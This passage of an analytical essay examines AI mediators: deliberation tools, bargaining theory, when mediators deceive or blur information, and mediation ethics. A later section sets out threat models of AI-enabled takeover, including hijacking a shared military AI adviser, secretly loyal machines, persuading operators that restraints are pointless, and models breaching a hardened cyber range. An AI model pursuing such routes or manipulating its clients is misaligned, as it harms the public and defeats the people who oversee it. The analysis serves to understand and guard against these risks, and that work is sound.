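Another objection is that a group can agree without deliberating. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that, in the tradition Habermas helped to found, a decision is legitimate because of the quality of the reasoning behind it, and adding up preferences is not enough. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation*, points out that participants in the Habermas Machine only write twice and evaluate twice, always alone. They never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. Habermas thought people should argue with a willingness to agree, but he regarded actual consensus as unattainable. However, a well-founded disagreement counts as a failure for a machine built to produce agreement.

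*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) concludes from this and similar criticism that people must be able to trace and contest how the system used their contribution.

Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can record a disagreement, and people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it. Writing in private also protects people from social pressure and from louder members of the group. In surveys, participants usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt pushed towards a view. The machine can't check facts, so misinformed opinions can produce a misinformed statement. The designers want to embed it in a larger process with safeguards such as expert testimony.

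In the experiment where people read each other's opinions, participants saw the others' actual arguments and didn't converge, whereas people who read the machine's group statements did. Perhaps a good summary lets people recognise a reasonable position that they would have missed in five separate paragraphs, which would be honest persuasion. Or perhaps people move towards whatever they are told their group thinks, which would be closer to manipulation. Researchers could test this by giving some groups a statement that misreports their common ground. If people converged on that just as readily, their agreement would be weak evidence about their reasons.

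## Whether a mediator can succeed without misleading anyone

People have little reason to misstate their opinion on the voting age to the Habermas Machine, but Ruth and Omar have a good reason to misstate their limits, because the price depends on what they tell the mediator.

Suppose each limit is equally likely to be any figure from $180,000 to $280,000, and Ruth and Omar each know only their own. The mediator asks for both limits and, if they overlap, sets the price halfway between them. Ruth would accept as little as $200,000. If Omar answers honestly, she does best by claiming she needs at least $226,667. This cuts the chance of a sale from 80% to 53%, but raises her average gain from $16,000 to $21,333.

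Omar has the same reason to understate his limit. If each makes the claim that serves them best, given how the other exaggerates, Ruth asks for $218,333, Omar offers $241,667, and they still agree on $230,000. But if Omar could pay only $220,000, he would offer $215,000, less than Ruth asks, and the sale would fail, though $210,000 would have suited them both.

### Why some good deals have to fail

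Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no mediator can prevent every failure of this kind. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller of a single item, who each know only their own price limit and can refuse to take part. If the ranges of possible limits overlap and no outsider adds money, no procedure can both make honesty each party's best strategy and produce a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

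One procedure does make Ruth and Omar honest, but it needs outside money. The mediator pays Ruth whatever Omar gives as his limit and charges Omar whatever Ruth gives as hers, so neither can improve their own price by lying. But Ruth receives $260,000 and Omar pays $200,000, so somebody else has to supply $60,000. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated the smallest subsidy that would work. If both limits are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the subsidy averages 1/6, which is also the average gain from making every worthwhile trade.

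Without a subsidy, the best procedure that rewards honesty allows a trade only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A gap of size d has probability density 1 − d, so the average gain is

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which equals 9/64.

That is 84% of the possible 1/6. The procedure loses the least valuable 44% of the worthwhile deals. For the bakery, where the range is $100,000 wide, the mediator would have to refuse any sale with a gap below $25,000.

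A dishonest mediator can't escape this limit if people know what to expect from it. For any procedure, however much bluffing it involves, there is an honest one with the same results. People report their true limits, and the procedure builds in the exaggeration they would otherwise have done themselves. Economists call this the *revelation principle*.

Lying can still help once. Suppose the mediator has promised to refuse sales with small gaps, and Ruth and Omar have honestly told it $200,000 and $220,000. It could break its promise and arrange a sale at $210,000, which would please them both. But when later clients hear about this, they will go back to exaggerating.

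An honest mediator can also do harm if it charges too much. Myerson and Satterthwaite studied a case where the buyer's and seller's values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They found that a broker who controls all trade and maximises its own profit will arrange a deal only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. On average, this loses half of the possible gains from trade, and the broker keeps half of the rest.

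### Ways around the theorem

The theorem depends on its assumptions, and a mediator can sometimes change the situation so that they no longer hold.

If people had to take part, other procedures would produce every worthwhile deal without a subsidy, but some people could expect to lose by participating, and a mediator can't force them to. The problem can also disappear when only a few limits are possible. In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the seller's limit is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile sale, and nobody gains by lying. The impossibility returns if there is even a small chance of every limit in between.

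Adding more things to trade may help too. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies when two people with two assets can make every worthwhile trade. In the bakery example, a good mediator's main contribution is to add Ruth's promise not to compete. If the promise is worth $30,000 to Omar and Ruth gives up little by making it, it widens the gap between their limits, so they are more likely to reach a deal even if they both exaggerate. When two sides are only haggling over a price, a mediator may add nothing. In the example with limits between 0 and 1, having both sides name a price at the same time and splitting the difference achieves the best possible result, 9/64.

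*Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) examines traders who think only a few steps ahead, and so may not exaggerate in the optimal way. The impossibility still holds for these traders if the mediator uses only procedures that make honesty look best to them. According to an earlier version of the paper, the best procedure for them involves "tacit exploitation of predictably incorrect beliefs". A mediator that used such a procedure would make more deals by taking advantage of its clients' mistakes, which comes close to manipulating them.

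The last way around the theorem is for the mediator to learn people's limits without relying on what they claim. Ruth can't fool a mediator by overstating her limit if it has seen her accounts or can tell from conversation what she would accept. Skill at reading people could therefore make possible some honest deals that the theorem would otherwise rule out.

### Why a mediator who only wants peace isn't believed

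Suppose the mediator tells Omar that Ruth will walk away unless he raises his offer. If this is true, the warning could save the sale. But a mediator that cares only about getting a sale would say it even if it were false, so Omar has little reason to believe it.

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) makes this argument about war. In the model, a country holds 60% of a disputed territory and doesn't know whether its rival would fight for more. The country can give up some territory to reduce the risk of war. A mediator has information about the rival's resolve, and in Kydd's numerical example this information is right 60% of the time.

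Suppose the mediator's information suggests that the rival doesn't want to fight. If the mediator reports this honestly, the country offers to settle for 50% of the territory, and the risk of war is 20%. If the mediator says the opposite and the country believes it, the country offers to settle for 42%, and the risk falls to about 3%. A mediator that wants only peace will therefore lie, and because the country can work this out, it ignores the mediator's warnings even when they are true. To be believed, the mediator has to care how much territory the country keeps. Otherwise it has no reason to admit that a concession is unnecessary.

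Kydd illustrates this with two cases. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American mediator, Alexander Haig, sent word to Argentina's leader that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but the leader replied that the British wouldn't. Haig sympathised with Britain, so he would have had reason to give the same warning even if it were false. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin warned Slobodan Milosevic, the Serbian leader of Yugoslavia, that NATO might invade, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd thinks this warning was credible because Russia was friendly to Serbia. Two cases are too few to settle the question, and Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer sided with Serbia and the threat of invasion was unimportant.

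Even a mediator whom people believe may not make war less likely. Kydd says that credible mediation reduces the risk, but with the values above it doesn't. The risk of war is 20% after an honest report that the rival is reluctant, because the country becomes bolder, and 5% after an honest report that the rival is determined. The two reports are equally likely, so the added risk from the first cancels the benefit of the second, and the average is 12.5%, the same as with no mediator.

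### Whether a truth constraint would help

A truth constraint that the parties could verify would solve the credibility problem. If Omar could check that the mediator's software never asserts anything it has reason to think false, he could believe its warnings even though it is neutral. Human mediators have weaker ways of earning this trust. Building on Kydd's model, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies risk more by deceiving because a free press is more likely to expose them.

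The constraint wouldn't stop Ruth from bluffing. She could tell the mediator that she will accept nothing below $255,000, and if it believed her, it would pass the claim on without lying. Kydd makes the same point about countries, which have as much reason to bluff to a mediator as to each other.

It also wouldn't cover silence. The mediator could warn Omar whenever Ruth is determined and say nothing when she isn't. If Omar knows that the mediator always has an opinion about this, he can infer from its silence that she will give way. But if he thinks it might not know, the mediator can mislead him without making any false statements. Omar therefore needs to know how the mediator decides what to reveal, as well as whether its statements are true.

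### How blurring can make peace more likely

A mediator who follows the right rule can do better by revealing less. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) showed this in *Mediation and Peace* for disputes where each side knows only its own strength. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) turned the 2015 model into a game with convenient numbers in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*.

Two players share 100 points. Each has a 50% chance of being strong and otherwise is weak. If they fight, only 70 points remain. A strong player takes all 70 from a weak one, and equals get 35 each. Before this, each player privately tells the mediator whether they are strong or weak. The mediator then follows a rule that both of them know:

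| What the players report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends 50 each |
| One strong and one weak | Recommends 70 for the strong player and 30 for the weak one with probability 5/8, otherwise 50 each |
| Both strong | Recommends 50 each with probability 1/2, otherwise walks out, and they fight |

A strong player who knew that the other was weak would reject 50 points and fight for 70. But a recommendation of 50 each doesn't reveal this. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the other player is weak is

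(1/2 × 3/8) / (1/2 × 3/8 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 3/7.

Fighting would therefore earn 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50 points on average, so the strong player may as well accept.

The rule also removes any reason for a weak player to pretend to be strong, because honesty and pretending both average 43.75 points overall. An honest weak player gets 50 points against a weak opponent and an average of 37.5 against a strong one. A weak player who pretends to be strong gets an average of 62.5 against a weak opponent but only 25 against a strong one, because half the time the mediator walks out and the weak player loses everything.

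If everyone follows the rule, 87.5% of disputes end peacefully. When players honestly tell each other their strength instead, a strong player who meets a weak one always demands 70. Weak players are then more tempted to pretend to be strong, so fights between strong players have to be more common to deter them, and at best 80% of disputes end peacefully. Hörner and colleagues found that an arbitrator who could enforce settlements would do no better than this mediator.

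The mediator must be willing to walk out when two players both report that they are strong, even though both would then accept 50 points. Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator that can't commit to this loses its advantage over direct talks. Kydd doubts that a real mediator who wants to prevent war would let talks fail on purpose. Software could make the commitment more convincingly, provided that nobody can override it.

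Blurring doesn't help in every dispute. Casella and colleagues cite Fey and Ramsay's finding that mediation has no advantage over direct talks if each side's secret is how much a fight would harm it, rather than how strong it is. Ruth's lowest price is more like the secret about harm, because it affects what she will accept but not what the bakery is worth to Omar.

### What happened in the laboratory

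Casella and colleagues had 72 people play this game. In some rounds players messaged each other directly, and in others they messaged a computer mediator whose rule stayed on the screen. Confidentiality made people more honest, with weak players admitting weakness in 57% of their messages to the mediator but only 31% of their messages to the opponent.

But peace was no more common. The rule leaves a strong player exactly indifferent between accepting 50 points and fighting. If even a few weak players pretend to be strong, an offer of 50 is more likely to mean that the opponent is weak, and fighting becomes the better choice. In the experiment, many players pretended to be strong and many rejected offers. Each player lost little through these mistakes, but together the mistakes caused a lot of conflict. A mediator for real disputes would need a rule that tolerates more mistakes, though in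 theory such a rule would prevent fewer fights.

In other rounds, a third participant mediated without having to follow any rule. Weak players were honest with these mediators 38% of the time. Another 72 people played a version in which each player had only a one-in-three chance of being strong. Across the two versions, peace was about 8 percentage points less common with human mediators than with direct messages. The human mediators were untrained, and because they dealt with different players each round, they couldn't build a reputation for walking out.

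### Blurring by a known rule and lying

A strong player who hears "50 each" doesn't learn whether the opponent is weak, but doesn't form a false belief either. If the mediator follows its rule, the opponent is weak in three out of seven such cases, and the player's estimate matches that probability.

Now suppose the mediator secretly recommends 50 points each to everyone. Nobody fights as long as the players trust the published rule. But strong players still think there is a 3/7 chance that their opponent is weak, when the chance is actually 1/2, so they accept 50 points although fighting would earn them 52.5 on average. This is deception, even though a recommendation isn't a statement that a fact-checker could call false. Whether the mediator is blurring or lying depends on whether it follows the rule that people think it follows.

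Publishing a rule is easy for a game with two levels of strength but harder for a real dispute. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, an essay on persuasive AI, the economist Tadepalli expects that listing every possible state of the world will usually be impossible in practice. A mediator that talks to Ruth for an hour learns many things that no table of reports could cover.

### The same mathematics in a manipulator's hands

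A known rule prevents deception, but the person who writes it can still use it to steer people. In an example from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can't hide or falsify results but can choose what kind of investigation to carry out.

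If the investigation reveals everything, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An implicated defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts all 60.

The judge understands all of this and still can't do better. Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs average to the original 30%, so the prosecutor can divide the cases into 40 in which the judge is certain of innocence and 60 in which the evidence is just strong enough to convict. The peace-seeking mediator does something very similar when it makes a 50-point offer just ambiguous enough for a strong player to accept.

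A dishonest mediator could use the prosecutor's method on Ruth. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that Omar can't pay more than $205,000, and would accept that price if she thought the chance was at least 50%. The mediator could ask an accountant for a review that always finds "signs of strain" if Omar can't pay more, and finds them 3/7 of the time if he can. Ruth would then accept $205,000 in 60% of cases. To design the review, the mediator would need to know how likely she thinks it is that Omar can't pay more, and how likely she would have to think it was before she accepted.

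The same mathematics describes both uses, so they have to be told apart by who gains. Without any evidence, the judge would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100. The prosecutor's investigation doesn't make the judge more accurate, and it leads to 30 innocent people being imprisoned. In the mediation game, strong players average 52.5 points, the same as they would get from fighting, while weak players average 43.75 instead of 17.5, so both players could agree to the rule before finding out how strong they are.

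The prosecutor's method can also work when some reports are faked. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a sender who sometimes secretly replaces the official report with a message of its own choice. Suppose the judge knows that a certain share of reports are fakes that always point to guilt. The prosecutor can compensate by making the official investigation stricter, and still get 60 convictions, until the share of fakes passes 3/7. Beyond that, the judge ignores every report. A mediator could therefore break its own rule fairly often, and clients who knew this could still have good reason to act on what it says. Their continued use of it is therefore only weak evidence that it is honest.

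### Whether human mediators think deception is part of the job

Human mediators face these temptations daily and disagree about them. Krivis's *The truth about deception in mediation* (2007) calls deception the "raw material which drives negotiation of litigated cases". Cooley's *Mediation Magic* compares mediators to magicians and tries to separate acceptable deception from abuse. The Eastern District of New York's 2018 workshop for lawyers, *Ethics for Mediation Advocates*, included material on the ethical limits of "acceptable deception".

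An obvious weakness of the comparison with magic is that a magician's audience comes wanting to be fooled. Experienced lawyers may expect some bluffing from everyone in a mediation, but Colorado Lawyer's *From Gladiators to Counselors* points out that many people now enter mediation by court order, without a lawyer and knowing little about its conventions. Because they don't expect to be deceived, they can't consent to it.

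James Coben, a law professor, is more critical. His *Barnacles, Aristocracy and Truth Denial* (2015) contrasts the ideals of self-determination and neutrality with what happens in many lawsuits, where the parties are "literally locked away from one another". Each party then depends on the mediator for news of the other, as Ruth and Omar do.

But Coben and Love (2010), in *Trick or Treat*, describe even helpful interventions as inevitably manipulative, in the broad sense that they change the course of the bargaining. They propose asking whether a move serves a legitimate goal that helps the parties decide for themselves, and whether it puts one side at a disadvantage or undermines the integrity of the mediator or the process. They also consider a move more problematic the more the mediator hides it. By these standards, a published rule for blurring is acceptable and the invented $205,000 ceiling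 is not.

Professional codes are stricter about what mediators may say than about what the parties' lawyers may say. The American *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) forbid mediators from knowingly misrepresenting any material fact, and require them to keep what they hear in private sessions confidential unless the person who said it agrees to its disclosure. The American Bar Association's rules for lawyers also forbid false statements of material fact, but under their official commentary, statements about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. Omar's lawyer could therefore claim that Omar's limit is $205,000 when it is really $260,000, but a mediator who knew the real limit could not.

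Courts can sometimes enforce these duties. *The Irony of Mediator as Problem Maker* (Tetunic, 2018) discusses *Vitakis-Valchine*, a Florida case in which the court recognised a mediator's misconduct as a reason to set aside an agreement. But a party first has to discover the misconduct, which can be hard because mediation takes place in private.

### What needs secrecy and what needs lies

Much of a mediator's work doesn't require misleading anyone. It can openly explain what will happen if talks fail, suggest new terms such as one party's promise not to compete, write the contract and arrange a deposit to back it.

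The mediator has to keep secret any facts that would weaken someone's bargaining position. These include the two limits, Ruth's deadline and how much Omar fears a rival shop. If Ruth knew about that fear, she could charge more for her promise. Blurring also requires secrecy, because a strong player who learned what the other had reported would reject some of the offers. But the mediator can publish the rule it applies to the parties' information, since only the information itself has to stay secret.

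A mediator needs to lie only to reach deals that someone would refuse if they knew the truth, or that the mediator had promised not to make. Some of those deals would still be good, such as the sale with a $20,000 gap. In Kydd's example, a lie would cut the risk of war from 20% to 3% if the country believed it, and a mediator in a crisis that will never be repeated might think this worth damaging its reputation. An AI mediator will rarely be in that position. If thousands of people use the same model, a lie discovered in one dispute gives all of them a reason to stop trusting the model.

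## What social skill adds to an attempt at takeover

According to the fourth step of the pessimistic argument, a system far better than people at deceiving, manipulating and coercing could gain control over them against their will. How much social skill helps depends largely on how many people have to cooperate.

In the past, seizing a country has required many people to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to obey. It examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state, assuming AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development. Its scenarios are invented, so they show what each route would require but aren't evidence that any would work.

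### Winning allies and followers

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but militaries in mature democracies rarely even attempt one. According to Forethought, this is because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

Whether commanders join a coup depends on what they expect the others to do. Suppose a coup succeeds if at least three of five commanders join. A commander gains 1 point by joining a successful coup, loses 4 by joining a failed one, and gets 0 by staying out, so joining makes sense only if the chance of success is above 80%. If the commanders think each of the others is 20% likely to join, a commander who joins has an 18% chance of success, so they all stay out. If they think each of the others is 60% likely to join, the chance is 82%, so they all join.

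A coup plotter only has to change what each commander expects the others to do, not what the commanders want. Forethought notes that coups often succeed by creating the impression that they can't fail. An honest broker does something similar when each party would sign an agreement if it expected the rest to sign. But the broker can show each party which others have already signed, while the plotter has to claim support that doesn't exist yet.

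A leader could also use AI to win elections. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state has sole access to AI with superhuman skill in political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis, and his party wins landslides. He also uses AI to watch the population, prosecute opponents selectively and stage a cyberattack that gives him a pretext for emergency powers. Persuasion brings him votes, but he needs the other measures to stop people from removing him when they change their minds.

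Forethought says it isn't clear how large an advantage AI will have over people in strategy and persuasion. It recommends sharing these abilities with the public where possible, because rivals who have them can keep each other in check. It doesn't want military abilities shared widely, and recommends that several government bodies oversee them.

### Steering decision-makers

Someone who can influence a few powerful people doesn't need a mass following. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most of a country's military personnel use the same AI system for strategic advice. Plotters gain control of it and use it to tell all its users at once that a coup has broad support and is virtually certain to succeed.

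The message works because most officers already rely on this adviser, which is more capable than its competitors, and they all hear the same thing from it, so it doesn't have to be eloquent. The plotters need some theory of mind, since they have to know that officers will go along with a coup they believe has already succeeded. But the plotters get more power from their position than from their skill with words. To change that position, governments could buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, as Forethought recommends. Competing advisers already exist in the scenario and most people use the best one, so this would help only if officers consulted more than one.

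Steering a leader for months would take more skill. The adviser would have to earn the leader's trust, learn what the leader wants and fears, predict how the leader will react to each piece of advice, and keep its story consistent when other people disagree. Of all the routes, this one depends most on social skill and is closest to a mediator's work.

### Replacing followers with loyal machines

Forethought is most concerned about AI that makes followers unnecessary. A leader whose soldiers and officials are machines loyal only to the leader doesn't have to win anyone over, and strikes lose their effect if machines can do the strikers' work. The machines could be openly loyal because the leader insisted on it, or secretly loyal because someone arranged it during their development. They wouldn't have to replace a whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters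 could keep the rest of the military from intervening.

A rough calculation shows why replacing people with obedient machines could help a coup more than better persuasion. Suppose a coup needs 200 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and alerting others. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. A very good persuader who halves each person's chance of refusing raises this to 37%. Replacing all but five of the people with machines instead raises it to 95%. To match that with all 200 people, the persuader would have to make each of them about forty times less likely to refuse.

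Social skill still matters before the machines are in place, because someone has to approve them and Forethought expects pressure to make military AI follow the law rather than one person's orders. A head of state with exclusive access to a superhuman adviser could ask it how to overcome that resistance. Persuasion would become unnecessary once the loyal machines were in place. It might not be needed even before then, since a head of state already has authority over the military, and in a war or other crisis people may accept new weapons without looking closely at whose orders the weapons follow.

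This route requires machines that can fully replace soldiers, and Forethought acknowledges that it depends on AI far more advanced than 2025 systems. Some of the necessary abilities have since improved quickly, including one that requires no contact with people.

### Breaking in without persuading anyone

Someone who can break into Omar's bank account can steal from him without knowing what he is afraid of. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an experiment in which two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. In earlier networks of this kind, the designers had planted a weakness for models to find. This network, called Zero Energy, had no planted weakness and had stronger defences. The models had to work out for themselves how to gain administrative control of the research department's computers.

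Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, whereas the institute had spent five months building the network. A model had first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company only in April.

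The network had no real users, so the models couldn't have tricked anyone into helping them. They got in through technical research alone, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives several reasons to interpret the result cautiously. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the attack. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended.

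Having real people in the experiment could have made the attack easier or harder. The models could have tried to trick employees, which is how many human attackers get in. Defenders might have noticed the attack and responded, and the models would then have had to predict the defenders' next moves. The experiment shows that a model can be dangerous without using social skill, though social skill would probably help an attacker in a real organisation.

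Breaking into a network is also not enough to take over a country. According to Forethought, an attacker could seize military force by hacking only once militaries rely heavily on autonomous weapons, and would have to disable or control many of them at once. Without such weapons, hacking could still help a conventional coup, for example by giving plotters control of the officers' AI adviser, but the plotters would also have to convince soldiers. Whoever seized power would still face a population that didn't want to obey. Threats could make people comply without persuading them that the new rulers are right, but the rulers would need force to back up those threats.

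The routes therefore differ in how much they depend on each of the three skills:

| Route | Working out what people think | Planning around their responses | Persuading them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning followers | Helpful | Necessary | Necessary |
| Steering decision-makers | Necessary for lasting influence | Necessary | Necessary, though a trusted adviser needs little |
| Loyal machines | Helpful until they are in place | Helpful until they are in place | Helpful until they are in place, then unneeded |
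| Cyberattack | Unneeded | Helpful if there are defenders | Helpful if there are users to trick |

Understanding individuals is only "helpful" in the first row because o3 persuaded people in MindGames while asking them almost nothing.

### How developers' safety frameworks treat persuasion

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and describe what they will do if a model has them. The companies disagree about whether to include persuasion.

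OpenAI originally tracked it as one of four categories, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion when it dropped the category in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version that made the change, tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk has to meet five criteria:

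- There is a plausible way for the ability to cause severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm would be new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- People would feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to undo it.

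OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria and that many of the problems it raises need solutions at the level of society. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company says it will instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI doesn't say which criterion persuasion fails. The last seems the most likely, because changing many people's minds takes time and can be undone. The definition of severe harm counts deaths, injuries and financial losses, so it might miss a bloodless takeover even if nobody could ever reverse it.

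The framework still mentions social skill as part of other dangers. OpenAI says it is researching, but not yet tracking, whether a model can carry out a long operation such as a cyberattack without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into giving an attacker access or information. This fits the table's last row, where persuasion adds to an attack that could also succeed without it.

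In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had not kept persuasion even as a subject for research. More broadly, thezvi thinks that defending only against moves people can describe in detail is doomed to fail. The broader objection has some force for persuasion, since a system much better at it than any person might succeed in ways that people can't describe beforehand.

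Five months later, Google DeepMind made the opposite choice and announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a reasonably likely result. Before releasing such a model, the company has to review the evidence that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. Flynn and colleagues describe the threshold as part of staying ahead of emerging risks and as an application of the company's research on how AI manipulates people. In April 2026 the company added lower thresholds in some areas, to catch less extreme risks sooner.

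The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues on public policy, finance and health came out of that work. They show that a company can measure manipulation, which weakens one possible reason for leaving it off a list. But they measured changes of mind after short conversations, which are far from severe harm across a society. Akbulut and colleagues also argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it undermines their ability to decide for themselves. The EU's AI Act takes a narrower view and bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

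Events have supported OpenAI's decision to treat hacking as more urgent than persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI judged that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, couldn't yet pose severe risks in areas like cybersecurity. By August 2026 it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework, and Constantin reports that the Zero Energy results support this rating for both Astra models. This justifies ranking persuasion below hacking, but not ceasing to track persuasion.

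Both companies' thresholds also apply to a model's abilities, but much of the danger in Forethought's scenarios comes from who has access to those abilities. A persuasive model might be fairly safe when everyone can use it but not when only one head of state can, and a test of the model alone would give the same result in both cases.

### What a skilled mediator would still lack

Social skill is neither necessary nor sufficient for takeover. A group with enough loyal machines could take over with little of it, and even an extremely persuasive system can't keep control if people can change their minds and turn it off. The fourth step of the pessimistic argument therefore needs extra premises, most of which concern things that skill at mediation doesn't provide.

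The first is access. The bakery's mediator can influence only Ruth and Omar, who control nothing that would help anyone take over a country. The second is resources such as money, computing power and weapons, which Ruth's trust doesn't provide.

To take over, a mediator would also have to be free from interference. Ruth and Omar can walk out, and whoever runs the mediator can shut it down or read its messages. The mediator might use persuasion to weaken these restraints, for example by convincing the operator that they are a waste of time, but while it can still be switched off, it has to convince the right people before any of them becomes suspicious.

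Finally, a mediator would need a motive to attempt a takeover. The motive could arise by accident in training or come from people. A company or government that secretly controlled the mediator could supply both the motive and the resources, so the mediator's own good character is not enough to rule out a takeover.

A mediator could gain access to governments by doing its job well. If many governments came to rely on the same system to settle their disputes, it would know what each of them feared and would accept, and each would depend on it for news of the others. It would then hold much the same position as the military adviser in Forethought's scenario. Governments could avoid this by using several independently built mediators, without making any of them less skilled.

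## Coordination tools that need no model of anyone's mind

Besides using several independent mediators, people can limit a mediator's power by giving parts of its job to tools that don't understand people. A coin toss can settle who speaks first without a model of what the speakers want, so there is no such model for a manipulator to use.

### Three questions to ask about a tool

Most coordination tools are less simple than a coin. Three questions help to show how much use one could be to a manipulator:

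1. Does it model what a particular person believes or wants?
2. Does it choose its messages for their effect on that person?
3. Would it, or whoever runs it, gain by concealing anything from its users?

Keeping a client's secret isn't enough for a "yes" to the third question. An auction house protects bidders by keeping bids sealed until the deadline. But suppose the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, a rule that rewards honest bidding, and the bids are $260,000 and $230,000. An auctioneer who earns a commission and can see the bids gains by secretly adding a fake one of $259,000, which costs the winner another $29,000. *Private computation* prevents this by working out a result from inputs that stay secret from everyone else. The method in *Beyond Yao's Millionaires* (2024) splits each bid into random-looking pieces and gives them to separate computers, which together can identify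 the winner without any of them learning what anyone bid.

A simpler tool is the median rule, which picks the middle of the amounts people ask for. Suppose five neighbours want to spend $1,000, $2,000, $4,000, $7,000 and $10,000 on street lighting. If they spend the average, the neighbour who wants $10,000 can get it by claiming to want $36,000. Under the median rule they spend $4,000, however much that neighbour exaggerates. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule as long as each person has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it.

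Theory of mind may help the users of a coordination tool even when the tool itself has none. In the best-known method of *fair division*, one person cuts and the other chooses. The rule requires no knowledge of either person, but the cutter can benefit from knowing what the chooser wants. If Ruth divides the bakery's equipment and knows that Omar wants the ovens above all, she can put the ovens in one pile and almost everything else in the other, which he will probably leave for her.

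A *matching algorithm* pairs people or organisations, such as trainee doctors and hospitals, using the rankings they submit. An *assurance contract* is a pledge that binds only if enough others join. If lighting a street costs $10,000, each shopkeeper can safely promise $500 on condition that at least 19 others do the same.

The table applies the three questions to these tools and to some that do more of a mediator's work.

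| Tool | Models a person's beliefs or wants? | Chooses messages for their effect? | Gains by concealing something? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median voting rule | No | No | No |
| Fair division and matching | No, people state what they want | No | No |
| Assurance contract | No | No | Only if the organiser can fake pledges |
| Sealed bids | No | No | Only if the auctioneer can see or alter them |
| Private computation | No | No | No, if users can check the software |
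| Monitoring of agreements | A sensor doesn't, an AI auditor may have to | No | Only if the operator can keep or sell the data |
| Reputation system | No, it records behaviour | No | If the operator sells good ratings |
| Arbitration | Partly, to judge whose account is true | Partly, in explaining its decisions | If one side brings repeat business |
| Facilitation | Yes | Yes | If the operator favours an outcome |
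| Negotiating delegate | Yes | Yes | Yes, it hides its client's limit |

These answers hold only for rules that people can inspect. Dafoe and colleagues describe research that uses machine learning to design auctions and other institutions, and warn that rules that perform better may be harder for people to understand. A learned auction rule might work by predicting what each bidder will tolerate, and its users might have no way of knowing.

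### Finding out whether a deal is possible

Before Ruth and Omar spend weeks haggling, they might want to know whether his limit exceeds hers. A person they both trust could compare the two figures. *Settlement Escrows* (Gertner and Miller, 1994) proposed a similar procedure for lawsuits. Each side may submit a secret offer to an agent, such as a court clerk. If the defendant offers more than the plaintiff demands, the court imposes a settlement halfway between the two amounts. Otherwise the agent reveals nothing, not even whether anyone made an offer.

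Secrecy helps because openly making a reasonable offer can suggest a weak case, so each side waits for the other to go first. In a laboratory test, *Settlement escrows* (2004) found that significantly more cases settled when parties with unequal information could use an escrow, without anyone having to understand or persuade them.

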